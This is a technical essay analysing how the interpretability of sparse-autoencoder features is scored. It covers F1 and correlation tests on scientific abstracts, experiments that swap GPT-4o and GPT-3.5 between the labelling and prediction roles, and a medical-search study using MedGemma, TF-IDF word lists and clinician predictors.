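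In the last row, $r$ is undefined, and the Python library SciPy returns "not a number". Leaving such features out of an average would hide a complete failure to discriminate. F1 is still defined in this row. scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a common Python implementation, treats F1 as undefined only if there are no true positives, false positives or false negatives, which can't happen when three of the abstracts make the feature fire.

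### Eleven possible values of F1

Because exactly three abstracts make the feature fire, TP and FN always add up to 3. The formula for F1 becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + 3}$$

TP and FP can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which makes 16 combinations:

| Firing abstracts found (TP) | No false alarms | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
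| 3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

F1 can take only 11 different values here. A single changed answer can move a feature's score from 1 to 0.8, and no score falls between 0.86 and 1. The average over many features can still take intermediate values, but a cut-off for individual features is coarse. When O'Neill and colleagues select "highly interpretable" features for further analysis, they require both F1 and $r$ to be at least 0.8, which for F1 means at most one mistake in six answers. In another experiment they require more than 0.9, which means no mistakes.

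F1 also has a high baseline in this test. A predictor that always predicts that the feature fires scores 0.67, the same as one that identifies two of the three firing abstracts and has one false positive. Tossing a coin for each abstract scores 0.48 on average and meets the 0.8 requirement 11 percent of the time.

The correlation can take many more values, but six abstracts leave a lot of room for luck here too. If the confidences were random numbers from a normal distribution, with no relation to the truth, the probability of a correlation of at least $x$ would be

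$$P(r \ge x) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{3x}{4} + \frac{x^3}{4}$$

This is 8 percent for $x = 0.65$ and just under 3 percent for $x = 0.8$. Real confidences don't follow a normal distribution, so these figures are only a guide. Still, a correlation of 0.65 for a single feature is weak evidence that its label is good, and another six abstracts could give a very different value. A median of 0.65 across many features is stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a median near 0.

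As in OpenAI's test, a label that is too broad can get a perfect score. If a label fits every abstract on which the feature fires and a fifth of the others, there is a $0.8^3$, or 51 percent, chance that it fits none of the three abstracts on which the feature is silent. Oikarinen and colleagues observed a related effect when they tested how reliably different measures rank correct labels above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but its score dropped to 0.66 when strongly activating inputs made up half of the sample.

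### Correlations in the two fields

With GPT-4o as interpreter and GPT-4o-mini as predictor, the median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics SAEs and between 0.65 and 0.71 for the machine learning SAEs. Whether a feature fires on an abstract accounts for 96 percent of the variance in the predictor's confidence at a correlation of 0.98, and 42 percent at 0.65.

The gap between the fields may come from their subject matter. Astrophysics abstracts tend to name the objects they are about, such as the cosmic microwave background, and a predictor can look for those names. Machine learning papers share more of their methods and vocabulary, which could make it harder to tell whether an abstract fits a label such as "Sparsity in Neural Networks". O'Neill and colleagues did not test this explanation. The quality of the SAEs is unlikely to be the cause, since their reconstruction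 errors are almost the same.

*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop paper on the same research, reports higher interpretability scores for these SAEs than for SAEs trained on language-model activations. The higher scores do not by themselves mean that the features are clearer, because the test is easier than the token-by-token simulation often used for language-model features. The features may well also be easier to describe, since each one summarises a whole document.

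In both fields, the correlation fell as $k$ and $n$ increased. SAE64 reconstructs the embeddings much better than SAE16, but its features get lower scores. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that smaller SAEs probably learn coarser features, which are easier for the interpreter to identify. They found, for example, that all three astrophysics SAEs have a general feature for periodicity, but only SAE64 has one for "Quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars", a specific pattern in the brightness of one type of galaxy.

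This explanation places the difficulty with the interpreter, although the same researchers suggest that prediction is the harder step. The two views are compatible if the size of the SAE affects labelling and the choice of model affects prediction. But the decline may also have a cause that involves neither role. In SAE64, an abstract's 64th-strongest feature counts as firing just as much as its strongest. The mean activation is less than half that in SAE16, and the concept may be barely present in more of the test's firing abstracts. A better model in either role would be of limited help with these abstracts. Since $k$ and $n$ rise together across the three main SAEs, comparing these SAEs doesn't separate the effect of finer features from that of counting weaker activations.

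### Using the labels beyond the test

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the labels describe the effect of changing a feature. They turned 50 search queries in each field into embeddings and passed each one through the SAE. They then set one active feature to 0, raised the activation of an unrelated feature, converted the result back into an embedding and searched again. Another language model compared the ten papers found before and after the change, and had to choose from five labels the ones for the features that had changed.

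For comparison, a language model rewrote the query in words to achieve the same shift. At equal similarity to the original query, changing the features produced more correct identifications than rewriting, by about 20 percent at a cosine similarity of 0.75 (a cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). The labels therefore described both the abstracts on which the features fire and the features' effect on search results. This applies only to the best features, because the experiment used only those with F1 and $r$ above 0.9.

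In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues grouped features into families, each with one general feature and several narrower ones that tend to fire along with it. GPT-4o wrote a common label for each family from its members' labels, then predicted which abstracts would activate any of the members. The typical correlation for astrophysics was between 0.70 and 0.76, well below the 0.85 to 0.98 for single features, because one short label for several features is harder to predict from. The correlation was lower even though the predictor was the stronger model and the families contained only features that had already scored at least 0.8.

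The researchers also tested the effect of changing a label without changing the feature. The astrophysics SAE64 has a family of eight features about machine learning. They replaced each feature's label with that of the most similar feature in the machine learning SAE64. On average, the correlation fell by only 0.07 and F1 by 0.06. Replacing "Transformers" with "Transformer architectures and applications" made no difference to either score. But when "Automation in computational processes" replaced "Automation and Machine Learning", the correlation fell by 0.47 and F1 by 0.25. The predictor was sensitive to a label's meaning rather than its wording, so two interpreters that find the same concept should get nearly the same score even if one phrases it better.

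## Swapping GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 between the two roles

Before O'Neill and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as their predictor, they ran a smaller trial with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. They picked 50 features at random from the astrophysics SAE64 and calculated F1 and the Pearson correlation for different combinations of the two models as interpreter and predictor. Based on this trial, they suggested that prediction is the harder step.

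With GPT-3.5 as the predictor, GPT-4o's labels scored about the same as GPT-3.5's own. The choice of predictor mattered more, with GPT-3.5 scoring moderately lower than GPT-4o on F1 and significantly lower on correlation. O'Neill and colleagues give the averages only in a chart.

The tie is a rough estimate, because it comes from 50 features with six abstracts each. If the difference in correlation between a feature's two labels has a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average difference is $0.4/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.06. The trial could therefore easily miss a true advantage of 0.1 for GPT-4o's labels.

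### Two explanations for the tie

The two models may have written equally good labels, or GPT-4o's labels may have been better but GPT-3.5 was too weak a predictor to benefit from them. Suppose GPT-4o labels a feature "Quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars" and GPT-3.5 labels it "Blazars". A predictor that only checks whether an abstract is about blazars will give the same answers for both labels, even if the longer one is more accurate.

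The table shows invented correlations for these two cases. In case A the labels are equally good, and in case B GPT-4o's are better.

| Predictor | Case A: GPT-3.5's labels | Case A: GPT-4o's labels | Case B: GPT-3.5's labels | Case B: GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In both cases, the two models' labels tie when GPT-3.5 is the predictor, and GPT-4o's labels score much lower with GPT-3.5 as predictor than with GPT-4o. The cases differ only in the bottom row, where GPT-4o is the predictor. If GPT-4o's labels score higher than GPT-3.5's there, labelling matters too.

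In case B, we can't say how much each role contributes, because the answer depends on which is upgraded first. Starting from GPT-3.5 in both roles, upgrading the interpreter first adds nothing, and then upgrading the predictor adds 0.35. In the opposite order, the predictor adds 0.15 and the interpreter 0.20. The total gain is the same, but the predictor accounts for all of it in the first order and slightly less than half in the second.

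O'Neill and colleagues don't report in their text how the two sets of labels compared with GPT-4o as the predictor. They write in a caption that using GPT-3.5 as the predictor "appears to degrade performance similarly" whichever model wrote the labels. If they mean that both sets dropped by the same amount from their GPT-4o scores, the labels must have been about equally good with GPT-4o too, as in case A. But they may only mean that both sets scored similarly low with GPT-3.5, which fits either case.

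Lee and colleagues' results on GPT-2 neurons give some support to case B. Raters preferred some of GPT-4's labels, but those labels scored no higher when GPT-3.5 used them to predict the neurons' activations.

Even case A would not show that labelling is easy, because swapping the models only measures how much they differ at it, and they could be equally bad. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 both based their labels on a feature's top five abstracts, so both could miss what the feature responds to at lower activations.

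Prediction also doesn't seem to require a large model. After the trial, O'Neill and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the interpreter but used the smaller GPT-4o-mini for prediction, supposedly the harder task. Cost is a likely reason, since each feature needs one request for its label and six for the predictions. GPT-4o-mini still achieved high correlations on the astrophysics features, so GPT-3.5's low scores may be due more to that model's limitations than to the difficulty of prediction.

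### How much a different label can matter

A tie would be weak evidence about the labels' quality if predictors hardly responded to changes in a label. The substitution test gives some idea of how much they respond. In that test, eight astrophysics features received the labels of similar machine learning features. For six of the eight, neither score changed by more than 0.03. The other two account for almost all of the average drop in both scores.

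One of the two features, labelled "Deep learning", received the new label "CNNs and Applications". This is too narrow, because CNNs (convolutional neural networks) are only one type of deep learning. The correlation fell by 0.17 and F1 fell by 0.2. A perfect F1 would fall by the same amount if the predictor missed one abstract on which the feature fires.

The other is "Automation and Machine Learning", which lost far more with its new label, "Automation in computational processes". Of the eight pairs of features, this one had the most similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The SAEs had apparently learned nearly the same concept from two sets of papers, yet one label was much more useful for predicting activations on astrophysics abstracts. This result comes from only one feature and six abstracts, but it suggests that labelling can matter a great deal for individual features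 even when the average hardly changes.

O'Neill and colleagues ran this test to see whether SAEs from different fields learn the same concepts, but the same method could help explain the tie. If GPT-3.5's scores also fell when it received a label that was too narrow or too vague, it would be harder to argue that GPT-3.5 was too weak to use a better label.

A predictor may also ignore an explanation because it can predict well without one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this in a different task, where language models predict another model's decisions with and without an explanation. Explanations made of SAE concepts generally added only one to three points to the score, and the gain varied considerably between datasets. This is less of a concern with the scientific abstracts, because without the label the predictor has no information about which of the 9,216 features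 to predict.

### Why the correlation fell more than F1

O'Neill and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-3.5's correlation fell more than its F1 score. With six abstracts, F1 can take only a few values, and GPT-3.5's confidences varied much less than GPT-4o's because it was less likely to express high confidence in either direction.

The small number of F1 values doesn't explain much, because an average over 50 features can still fall by almost any amount.

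Low confidence is not enough either, since it doesn't lower the correlation by itself. To see what does, let $D$ be half the difference between the average confidence on firing abstracts and the average on silent ones, and let $w$ be the standard deviation of the confidences around their own group's average. With three abstracts in each group,

$$r = \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + w^2}}$$

The correlation depends only on the ratio of $w$ to $D$. If the group averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and $w$ is 0.2, the correlation is 0.97. If the averages shrink to 0.2 and −0.2 while $w$ stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.71. So GPT-3.5's smaller confidences would have lowered the correlation only if they were more uneven relative to the gap between the groups.

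A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve the size of the confidences, is that the same mistakes usually lower correlation more than they lower F1. The table is for a predictor that is equally confident in all six answers, so only its mistakes affect the scores.

| Mistakes | F1 | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One false alarm | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| One missed firing | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Two false alarms | 0.75 | 0.45 |
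| One of each | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two missed firings | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The correlation falls further than F1 in every row. A predictor that guesses has an average correlation of about 0 but an average F1 of about 0.5, so F1 has less room to fall. If GPT-3.5 simply made more mistakes, we would expect a moderate drop in F1 and a large drop in correlation.

Less varied confidences could also have lowered the average. If GPT-3.5 gave the same confidence all six times for a feature, that feature's correlation would be undefined, and it may have been counted as 0.

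Differences in confidence between features could also have lowered the score, but probably didn't, because O'Neill and colleagues describe their results as averages across the 50 features. The differences would matter if all the answers went into one calculation. For example, a predictor that answers everything correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and −0.9 for half of the features and 0.1 and −0.1 for the rest, has a correlation of 1 on each feature but only 0.78 across all the answers together.

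How much of the drop came from mistakes rather than uneven confidence affects the claim about prediction. A model may correctly identify which abstracts fit a label but give unreliable confidence scores. AUROC would help separate the two, since uneven confidence doesn't lower it as long as every abstract on which the feature fires ranks above every one on which it doesn't.

### What makes prediction difficult

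Prediction is likely to be difficult, whatever the trial shows, because the interpreter reads five complete abstracts on which the feature fires, but the predictor receives only one to eight words about them. The predictor can't use any detail that the interpreter leaves out. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". The label fits the texts on which the feature fires, but new texts that a language model wrote from the label did not activate the feature strongly.

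A label also doesn't specify how much of a concept a text must contain for the feature to fire. The SAE determines this with a numerical rule, but the predictor has to estimate it.

Language models often disagree about such borderline texts. Puri and colleagues had several models rate texts as expressing a concept not at all, partially or clearly, and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. The table shows how often the models agreed with GPT-4o for each of its three ratings.

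| Model | Not expressed | Partially expressed | Clearly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |

GPT-4o's ratings aren't necessarily correct, but agreement on partially expressed concepts was far lower for every model. Puri and colleagues exclude texts rated as partial from their scores. The test on scientific abstracts has no middle category.

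Weak activations are harder to recognise than strong ones, even when the task doesn't use a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people were shown a set of texts and had to find the one on which a feature didn't fire. They succeeded 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent when the feature fired most strongly on the other texts, against 20 percent for random guessing. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the texts themselves, so a better label or a stronger predictor might not remove it.

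The TopK rule also makes prediction harder, because whether a feature fires depends on the values of the other features. Suppose a feature for dust in galaxies in SAE64 has a raw value of 0.05 on two abstracts. In a narrowly focused abstract, the 64th-largest value among the other features may be 0.04, so the dust feature fires. In an abstract that covers many topics, the 64th-largest value may be 0.06, so the dust feature does not fire. The two abstracts contain equally strong evidence of dust, so the predictor would need information about thousands of other features to give different answers.

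In this test, such cases are probably rare among the abstracts on which the feature does not fire, because those abstracts are chosen at random and a random astrophysics abstract seldom contains the concept. Abstracts on which the feature fires only weakly are likely to cause more trouble.

Only some of these difficulties support the claim that prediction is harder than labelling. Under the TopK rule, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 lack the same information, so the rule does little to explain the gap between them. Borderline judgements are a better explanation, because stronger models may make them more accurately. Missing detail is partly a labelling problem, because the interpreter's prompt limits labels to eight words. A longer label could specify that a feature responds to an expression and not to belts in general.

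### Later comparisons

Many later studies can't separate the two roles because they use one model for both. *SAEBench* uses GPT-4o-mini to write labels and to predict from them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both interpreter and predictor, in a test much like the one on scientific abstracts, with five texts from physics papers on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't.

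Other studies keep a capable predictor fixed and change the interpreter, a comparison missing from the GPT-3.5 trial. Puri and colleagues compared six interpreters, using GPT-4o mini to evaluate all their labels. One measure, clarity, is whether texts written from the label activate the feature more strongly than random texts do. For responsiveness and purity, GPT-4o mini rates how well natural texts match the label. Responsiveness is how well the feature's activations separate matching texts from the rest, and purity is whether its strongest activations occur only on matching texts.

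| Interpreter | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The choice of interpreter clearly matters with a capable evaluator, but most of the difference comes from the weakest interpreters. GPT-4o is ahead of GPT-4o mini by only 0.02 or 0.03 on each measure. Puri and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 as an interpreter, but if it writes labels about as well as the better models in this table, it could plausibly tie with GPT-4o under any evaluator.

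*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports a similar near-tie in simulation. With Gemini Flash as the predictor and features from the small model Pythia-160M, Gemini Flash's own labels averaged 0.740 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.753, which is not surprising because the two interpreters are of similar strength. But only about 57 percent of the variance in the scores came from stable differences between features, so many features scored noticeably better with one interpreter's label than with the other's.

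*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) shows that better labels can still raise scores when the predictor stays the same. The reference labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B had a simulation score of 43.3 out of 100, and interpreters trained to label features could write labels that scored higher.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) swapped two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, between the roles. Each model labelled features of eight subject models, and the other used those labels to predict whether a feature would fire on a token. Delisle and Tan calculated the predictor's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" and scored the result by AUROC. This avoids the problem of uneven confidence in written numbers.

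For random features of standard SAEs, tested against random silent texts, Qwen's labels with Mistral's predictions did better for all eight subject models. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the reverse arrangement. But neither model predicted from its own labels, so both roles changed at once. If $L$ is a model's contribution as interpreter, $P$ is its contribution as predictor, and the two simply add up, the difference between the arrangements is

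$$(L_{\text{Qwen}} + P_{\text{Mistral}}) - (L_{\text{Mistral}} + P_{\text{Qwen}}) = (L_{\text{Qwen}} - L_{\text{Mistral}}) - (P_{\text{Qwen}} - P_{\text{Mistral}})$$

The advantage of about 0.03 could mean that Qwen is the better interpreter, that Mistral is the better predictor, or both.

Which arrangement did better also depended on the features and the test texts. Delisle and Tan tested the 100 features in each SAE that did the most damage to the subject model when removed. On these features, Mistral's labels with Qwen's predictions did better than the reverse for five of the eight subject models, by between 0.06 and 0.20. For random features, the two arrangements tied at 0.68 when the silent texts were ones on which a similar feature fires. Having each model also predict from its own labels would show how much of these differences came from each role.

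## The same test with small models on medical texts

O'Neill and colleagues ran their test with commercial OpenAI models. Diane Bouchacourt and Gaëtan Brison of the health-technology company Doctolib later ran a version that used a model of only 4 billion parameters both to label features and to predict when they fire. Their paper, *Explanations that Transfer*, also compares labels with two other descriptions of a feature: a list of characteristic words, which can be produced without a language model, and the example texts themselves. If labelling is the easier step, replacing the interpreter with something simpler should make the predictions only slightly worse.

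### Features for medical search

The SAEs are part of a medical search engine that ranks passages by how similar their sparse codes are to the question's. They are therefore trained both to reconstruct their inputs and to bring a question's code closer to the codes of passages that answer it. Most of the results are for an SAE with 3,072 features, 64 of which fire on each text. Its inputs are embeddings from BGE, an open embedding model.

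The training texts come from CURE, a collection of 244,600 passages from the biomedical literature with 2,000 clinical questions. Bouchacourt and Brison also took all their feature descriptions from CURE and reused them unchanged on five other collections. MIRIAD and NFCorpus consist mostly of medical research papers. The other three (Biology, Bioinformatics and Medical-Sciences) pair questions from the Stack Exchange forums with Wikipedia articles and other web pages.

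The interpreter and the predictor are both MedGemma 4B, which Google made by training its general-purpose Gemma 3 4B further on medical images and text (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). It correctly answers 64 percent of the medical exam questions in MedQA, compared with 87 percent for GPT-4o. Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*.

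For each feature, the interpreter receives the five passages and five questions with the highest activations, along with two passages on which the feature doesn't fire. It writes a topic of one to three words, a description of one or two sentences and up to ten keywords. GPT-4o was allowed only eight words for the scientific abstracts.

The predictor receives the description and one text, and outputs a probability between 0 and 1 that the feature fires. Its prompt asks for only the number, whereas GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step before answering. Each feature has up to three firing and three silent test texts, none of them from an article that contributed to the description. A text counts as firing only if the feature is among its 20 strongest, and as silent only if the feature doesn't fire at all. The test leaves out texts on which the feature ranks 21st to 64th. Because the rule uses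 ranks, it works on every collection, even if activations are generally lower on some. It also removes many of the weak activations that O'Neill and colleagues counted as firing, which should make the test easier.

### Describing a feature by counting words

The word lists rely on TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard method from search engines for finding the words that are typical of a text. In its basic form, the weight of word $w$ in text $d$ is

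$$\text{weight}(w, d) = f_{w,d} \times \log \frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $f_{w,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $n_w$ is the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose "patients" occurs in half of all texts and "osteomyelitis", a bone infection, in one of every thousand. The logarithms are then 0.69 and 6.9, so one mention of "osteomyelitis" weighs as much as ten mentions of "patients". A word that occurs in every text has a weight of 0.

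To describe a feature, Bouchacourt and Brison average these weights over the feature's five top passages and five top questions, then keep the words and word pairs with the highest averages. One feature gets the list "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised". MedGemma's label for the same feature has the topic "bone", a sentence about bone tissue and its regeneration and cells, and keywords such as "remodeling" and "vascularization". The word list includes a clearly unrelated word, "recognised", which an interpreter would leave out.

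The third description, the example texts, consists of the twelve texts that the interpreter received. The table shows the average correlation between the predictor's probabilities and whether the feature fired.

| Collection | Label | Word list | Example texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.308 |
| MIRIAD | 0.334 | 0.313 | 0.216 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.290 | 0.276 | 0.183 |
| Medical-Sciences | 0.286 | 0.281 | 0.173 |
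| NFCorpus | 0.257 | 0.236 | 0.190 |
| Biology | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.142 |

Even the best of these values is well below the medians of 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning abstracts. The smaller predictor is an obvious possible cause, but the texts, SAEs and prompts also differ. An average can also be lower than a median if a minority of features score very badly.

### Why the word list ties with the label

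On CURE, the word list and the label do equally well. This tie, like the one between GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's labels, could mean that the two descriptions are equally informative or that the predictor is too weak to benefit from the better one. The word list and the label also overlap, because the label comes with its own keywords.

The label that tied with TF-IDF came from a small interpreter, MedGemma, so a stronger one might do better. MedGemma also had less to compare the top texts with. It received only two passages on which the feature doesn't fire, while TF-IDF uses word frequencies from the whole collection, which are a much better guide to which words are merely common in medicine.

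The kind of feature probably matters as well. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) argues that an SAE trained on embeddings is a form of topic model. A topic model treats each text as a mixture of themes, and researchers usually describe each theme by its most likely words. If features are themes in this sense, a list of typical words is a natural description. Such a list would suit other features less well, such as the astrophysics feature that fires on papers refuting a theory, whatever their subject.

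In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, a feature with the topic "laboratory" seems to follow the words of a text more closely than its meaning. The search question is which laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoids, a class of drugs. One passage answers it by recommending blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, but the feature doesn't fire on this passage, which contains neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". A predictor that used the label's meaning might well get this case wrong, while one that only looked for the word would get it right. However, most of the passage is about patients' survival, so the feature may have failed to fire simply because other features had larger values.

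### The fall on new collections

Averaged over the other five collections, the correlation is 0.28 for labels, 0.27 for word lists and 0.18 for example texts. Each is about 40 percent lower than on CURE. Since the drop is similar for all three, the way the interpreter writes labels is unlikely to be the cause.

On Biology, the collection with the lowest scores, the predictor mainly misses firings. When it has a label and the feature is among a text's five strongest, it gives an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.46 on CURE. When the feature doesn't fire, the average is close to 0.05 for both collections. The concept may be harder to recognise in web pages than in research papers, or the feature may respond to something in web pages that CURE's top texts didn't contain. New labels based on Biology texts would help decide between these explanations, but Bouchacourt and Brison kept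 the CURE labels throughout.

They also found predictions were better on the collections where the SAE's search results were better, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.94. The search doesn't use labels or a predictor, so this could mean the features themselves carry over less well to some collections. But there are only five collections, and search with the original embeddings is also best on MIRIAD and worst on Biology.

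### A cautious predictor

MedGemma put 76 percent of its answers at or below 0.1. If half of the test texts are firing texts, at least 52 percent of those must have received such a low probability, even if every silent text did too. The prompt encourages low answers by describing only a small set of features as active on any one text. This is true of the SAE, where 64 of 3,072 features (about 2 percent) are active, but the prompt omits that firing texts make up a much larger share of the test.

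Low probabilities alone don't lower the correlation or the AUROC. On CURE, the AUROC is 0.739 for labels, 0.732 for word lists and 0.665 for example texts. With a label, the predictor therefore fails to rank the firing text above the silent one in about a quarter of the pairs, counting ties as half. So uneven confidence, which was one possible explanation for GPT-3.5's low scores, doesn't fully explain this predictor's modest correlation.

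Bouchacourt and Brison also checked whether the probabilities correlate with a feature's rank among all the features active on a text, which the predictor isn't given. For this check, they included features ranked 21 to 64. The table gives the average probabilities on CURE.

| Rank of the feature on the text | Label | Word list | Example texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.461 | 0.528 | 0.549 |
| 6–10 | 0.326 | 0.448 | 0.466 |
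| 11–15 | 0.312 | 0.371 | 0.419 |
| 16–20 | 0.225 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| 21–30 | 0.190 | 0.240 | 0.354 |
| 31–45 | 0.141 | 0.201 | 0.316 |
| 46–64 | 0.127 | 0.193 | 0.303 |
| Silent | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.269 |

The averages fall steadily in every column, so even low answers contain information about how strongly the feature fires. But an answer is a poor predictor for a single text, because the rank correlation between a feature's position and its probability is only −0.26 with labels.

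The table also suggests how much weak activations matter in tests that count them as firing. With labels, the average over the top 20 ranks is 0.33, 0.27 above the average for silent texts. If all 64 ranks were equally common in the test, the average would be 0.20 and the gap would shrink to 0.14. O'Neill and colleagues' test of SAE64 counted all 64 ranks as firing.

### Why example texts do worse

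The predictor does worse with the example texts than with the label, even though the examples contain everything the interpreter had to work with. The same model wrote the label, so the label can't contain medical knowledge that the predictor lacks. But the label makes the task simpler, because MedGemma only has to compare one concept with one text instead of working out the concept from the examples and applying it in a single step, without writing anything down in between.

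With example texts, MedGemma gives silent texts too high a probability. The table shows an average of 0.269, more than four times the average with labels. The probability for the strongest firing texts rises only slightly, so the gap between them and silent texts narrows from 0.40 to 0.28. MedGemma may be responding to what most medical texts have in common, despite the instruction in its prompt to look for the specific concept.

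A more capable predictor might not need the label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people were right 65 percent of the time when asked to pick out, without a label, the text on which the feature did not fire. Llama 3.1 8B, twice the size of MedGemma 4B, was right only 27 percent of the time, not far above guessing. Larger models agreed with people much more closely about which features were easy.

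So labelling is useful, at least for small models. Skipping it lowers the correlation on CURE by 0.13, though using a word count to produce the labels barely lowers it.

### Two other predictors

Bouchacourt and Brison gave the same descriptions and texts to Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B to check that the results don't depend on MedGemma. The columns headed "Others" are averages over the five collections other than CURE.

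| Predictor | Label, CURE | Label, Others | Word list, CURE | Word list, Others | Examples, CURE | Examples, Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.482 | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.311 | 0.372 | 0.190 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.440 | 0.279 | 0.439 | 0.268 | 0.308 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.360 | 0.178 | 0.373 | 0.215 | 0.382 | 0.106 |

Gemma 3 4B mostly does better than MedGemma, although MedGemma is the same model with additional medical training and scores almost 14 percentage points higher on MedQA. A lack of medical knowledge evidently doesn't limit prediction here.

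On CURE, when the predictors are given labels, the choice of predictor changes the correlation by up to 0.12. Replacing the label with a word list changes it by at most 0.03 for any of the three predictors. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' suggestion that prediction is the harder step, but this test doesn't also vary the labeller, as theirs did, because MedGemma wrote all the labels.

The better predictor benefits slightly more from labels on CURE, as we would expect if MedGemma was too weak to use them fully. But on four of the other five collections, Gemma 3 4B does better with word lists, and Qwen2.5-3B does better with them on all six. The embedding model matters too. For an SAE trained on Google's Gemini embeddings, MedGemma predicted better with labels on every collection, by 0.01 to 0.03. None of these differences is large enough to suggest that the labels have a substantial hidden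 advantage.

Example texts score highest only for Qwen2.5-3B on CURE. Qwen2.5-3B is the smallest of the three models, so this result doesn't fit the idea that only capable predictors benefit from examples. The model may have matched test passages to similarly worded examples, which would explain why its score with examples drops so far on the other collections.

The three predictors also agree most when they have labels. The correlation between two models' probabilities ranges from 0.49 to 0.83 with labels, from 0.42 to 0.71 with word lists and from 0.17 to 0.56 with example texts. Predictions made from labels therefore depend less on which model makes them, though agreement doesn't make them right.

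Changing what the models describe makes a bigger difference than any of these. When MedGemma labelled the individual numbers of the original BGE embeddings and predicted from those labels, the correlation on CURE was 0.210, less than half of the 0.440 for SAE features. Vectors trained for search in the same way, but without sparsity or extra dimensions, reached 0.317. OpenAI's experiment on GPT-2 had a similar result when it replaced single neurons with well-chosen directions.

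### Five medical experts as predictors

Bouchacourt and Brison also gave the predictor's task to five clinicians who work with Doctolib. They paired each of 30 features with one passage, and the feature fired on the passage in half of the pairs. Each clinician read the feature's description and the passage, then rated whether the feature would fire on a scale from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes").

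The average of the five ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth and an AUROC of 0.92. It was correct for 27 of the 30 passages, with three missed firings and no false alarms, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

The gap between 0.81 and MedGemma's 0.44 does not show that a better predictor would nearly double the score, because the 30 features were chosen at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. On CURE, where 2,379 features were scored, 60 is the top 2.5 percent. MedGemma's own correlation on such features must have been far above 0.44, since they were chosen for their high scores. Some will have qualified partly by luck, because each score is based on at most six texts.

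Averaging the experts' ratings also raises the correlation, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If all five are equally accurate and use the scale equally widely, the correlation of the average is

$$r_5 = r_1 \sqrt{\frac{5}{1 + 4\rho}}$$

where $r_1$ is a single expert's correlation with the truth and $\rho$ is the correlation between two experts' ratings. If $\rho$ were 0.6, for example, an average that reaches 0.81 would correspond to single experts at about 0.67. MedGemma's figure is for a single predictor.

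The two correlations also come from different calculations. MedGemma's is an average of separate correlations, one for each feature, while the experts' is a single correlation across 30 different features. The experts' correlation is also imprecise because there are so few passages, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.91.

The test shows that people can use the best of these labels, so the labels' high scores don't depend on an association that only MedGemma makes. Measuring how much a better predictor would raise scores would require having the experts and MedGemma judge the same passages for randomly chosen features.

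## Replacing strength prediction with yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no questions suit the SAEs for scientific abstracts and medical texts, which give each feature only one activation per text. Language-model features have an activation for every token, and the usual test for them in 2023 was simulation. EleutherAI introduced yes-or-no questions for these features too. Its open-source library, Delphi, labels features and scores the labels with several such tests, as Paulo and colleagues describe in a paper first posted in 2024.

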